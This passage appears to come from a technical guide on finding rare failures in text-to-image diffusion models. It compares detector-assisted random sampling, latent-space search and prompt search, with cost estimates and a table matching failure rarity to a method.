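Even a mediocre detector can extend random sampling to rarer failures. Suppose a failure appears in one image in 10,000, and a detector catches 80% of these failures but also flags 1% of ordinary images. On average, the program has to generate 12,500 images to catch one failure, and it also flags about 125 ordinary images. Generating the 12,500 images takes about 16 hours at the speed of Kumada and colleagues' diffusion model, but nobody has to supervise it. A person can then check the flagged images in about ten minutes.

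In the best case, a guided search finds a failure this rare in four screens, which takes about as much of a person's time. But this assumes that the failure lies along one direction of the latent space and that the rater can see every step towards it. The detector works without either condition, so it is the safer choice if the team has one or can train one.

Random sampling with the same detector is no longer practical for a failure that appears in one image in a million. Generating the required 1.25 million images would take 65 days on one graphics card, and a person would spend 17 hours checking false alarms. It then makes sense to use the detector's score to steer an automatic search.

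### Which method to try first

A team rarely knows the failure rate beforehand, so it should start with about 100 random images. If none shows a failure, the team can generate a screen of variants around the most suspicious one, as described earlier, to see whether the flaw changes gradually. Together these steps take about 120 judgements, which leaves 180 of the session's 300, or nine screens, for a guided search. If varying the latent vector barely alters the images, the team should change the prompt instead.

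In the table, "common" means at least one failure in 300 random images for a given prompt. The limits are approximate because they come from the calculations above rather than from trials. A partial score means a program can measure several relevant features, but nobody knows in advance how much weight each should have.

| Failure | Automatic score | Control of latent vectors | Content | Method to try first |
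|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Yes or no | Yes or no | Harmless | Random sampling, judged by eye |
| Common | Yes or no | Yes or no | Disturbing | Random sampling in short sessions, with a detector if there is one |
| Between 1 in 300 and 1 in 10,000 | Yes | Yes or no | Either | Random sampling with a detector, and people to check what it flags |
| Rarer than 1 in 10,000 | Yes | Yes | Either | Automatic latent search, and fresh raters to check the finds |
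| Rarer than 1 in 10,000 | Yes | No | Either | Automated prompt search |
| Rare | Partial | Yes | Harmless | Automatic latent search, with a person adjusting the goals |
| Rare, with visible near misses | No | Yes | Harmless | Human-guided latent search |
| Rare, with visible near misses | No | Yes | Disturbing | Latent search with a model as judge, if it agrees with people; otherwise short human-guided sessions |
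| Rare, without visible near misses | No | Yes | Either | Prompt writing, with random images from each prompt |
| Rare | No | No | Harmless | Prompt writing, with a program suggesting variations |
| Rare | No | No | Disturbing | Prompt writing from a prepared list, in short sessions |
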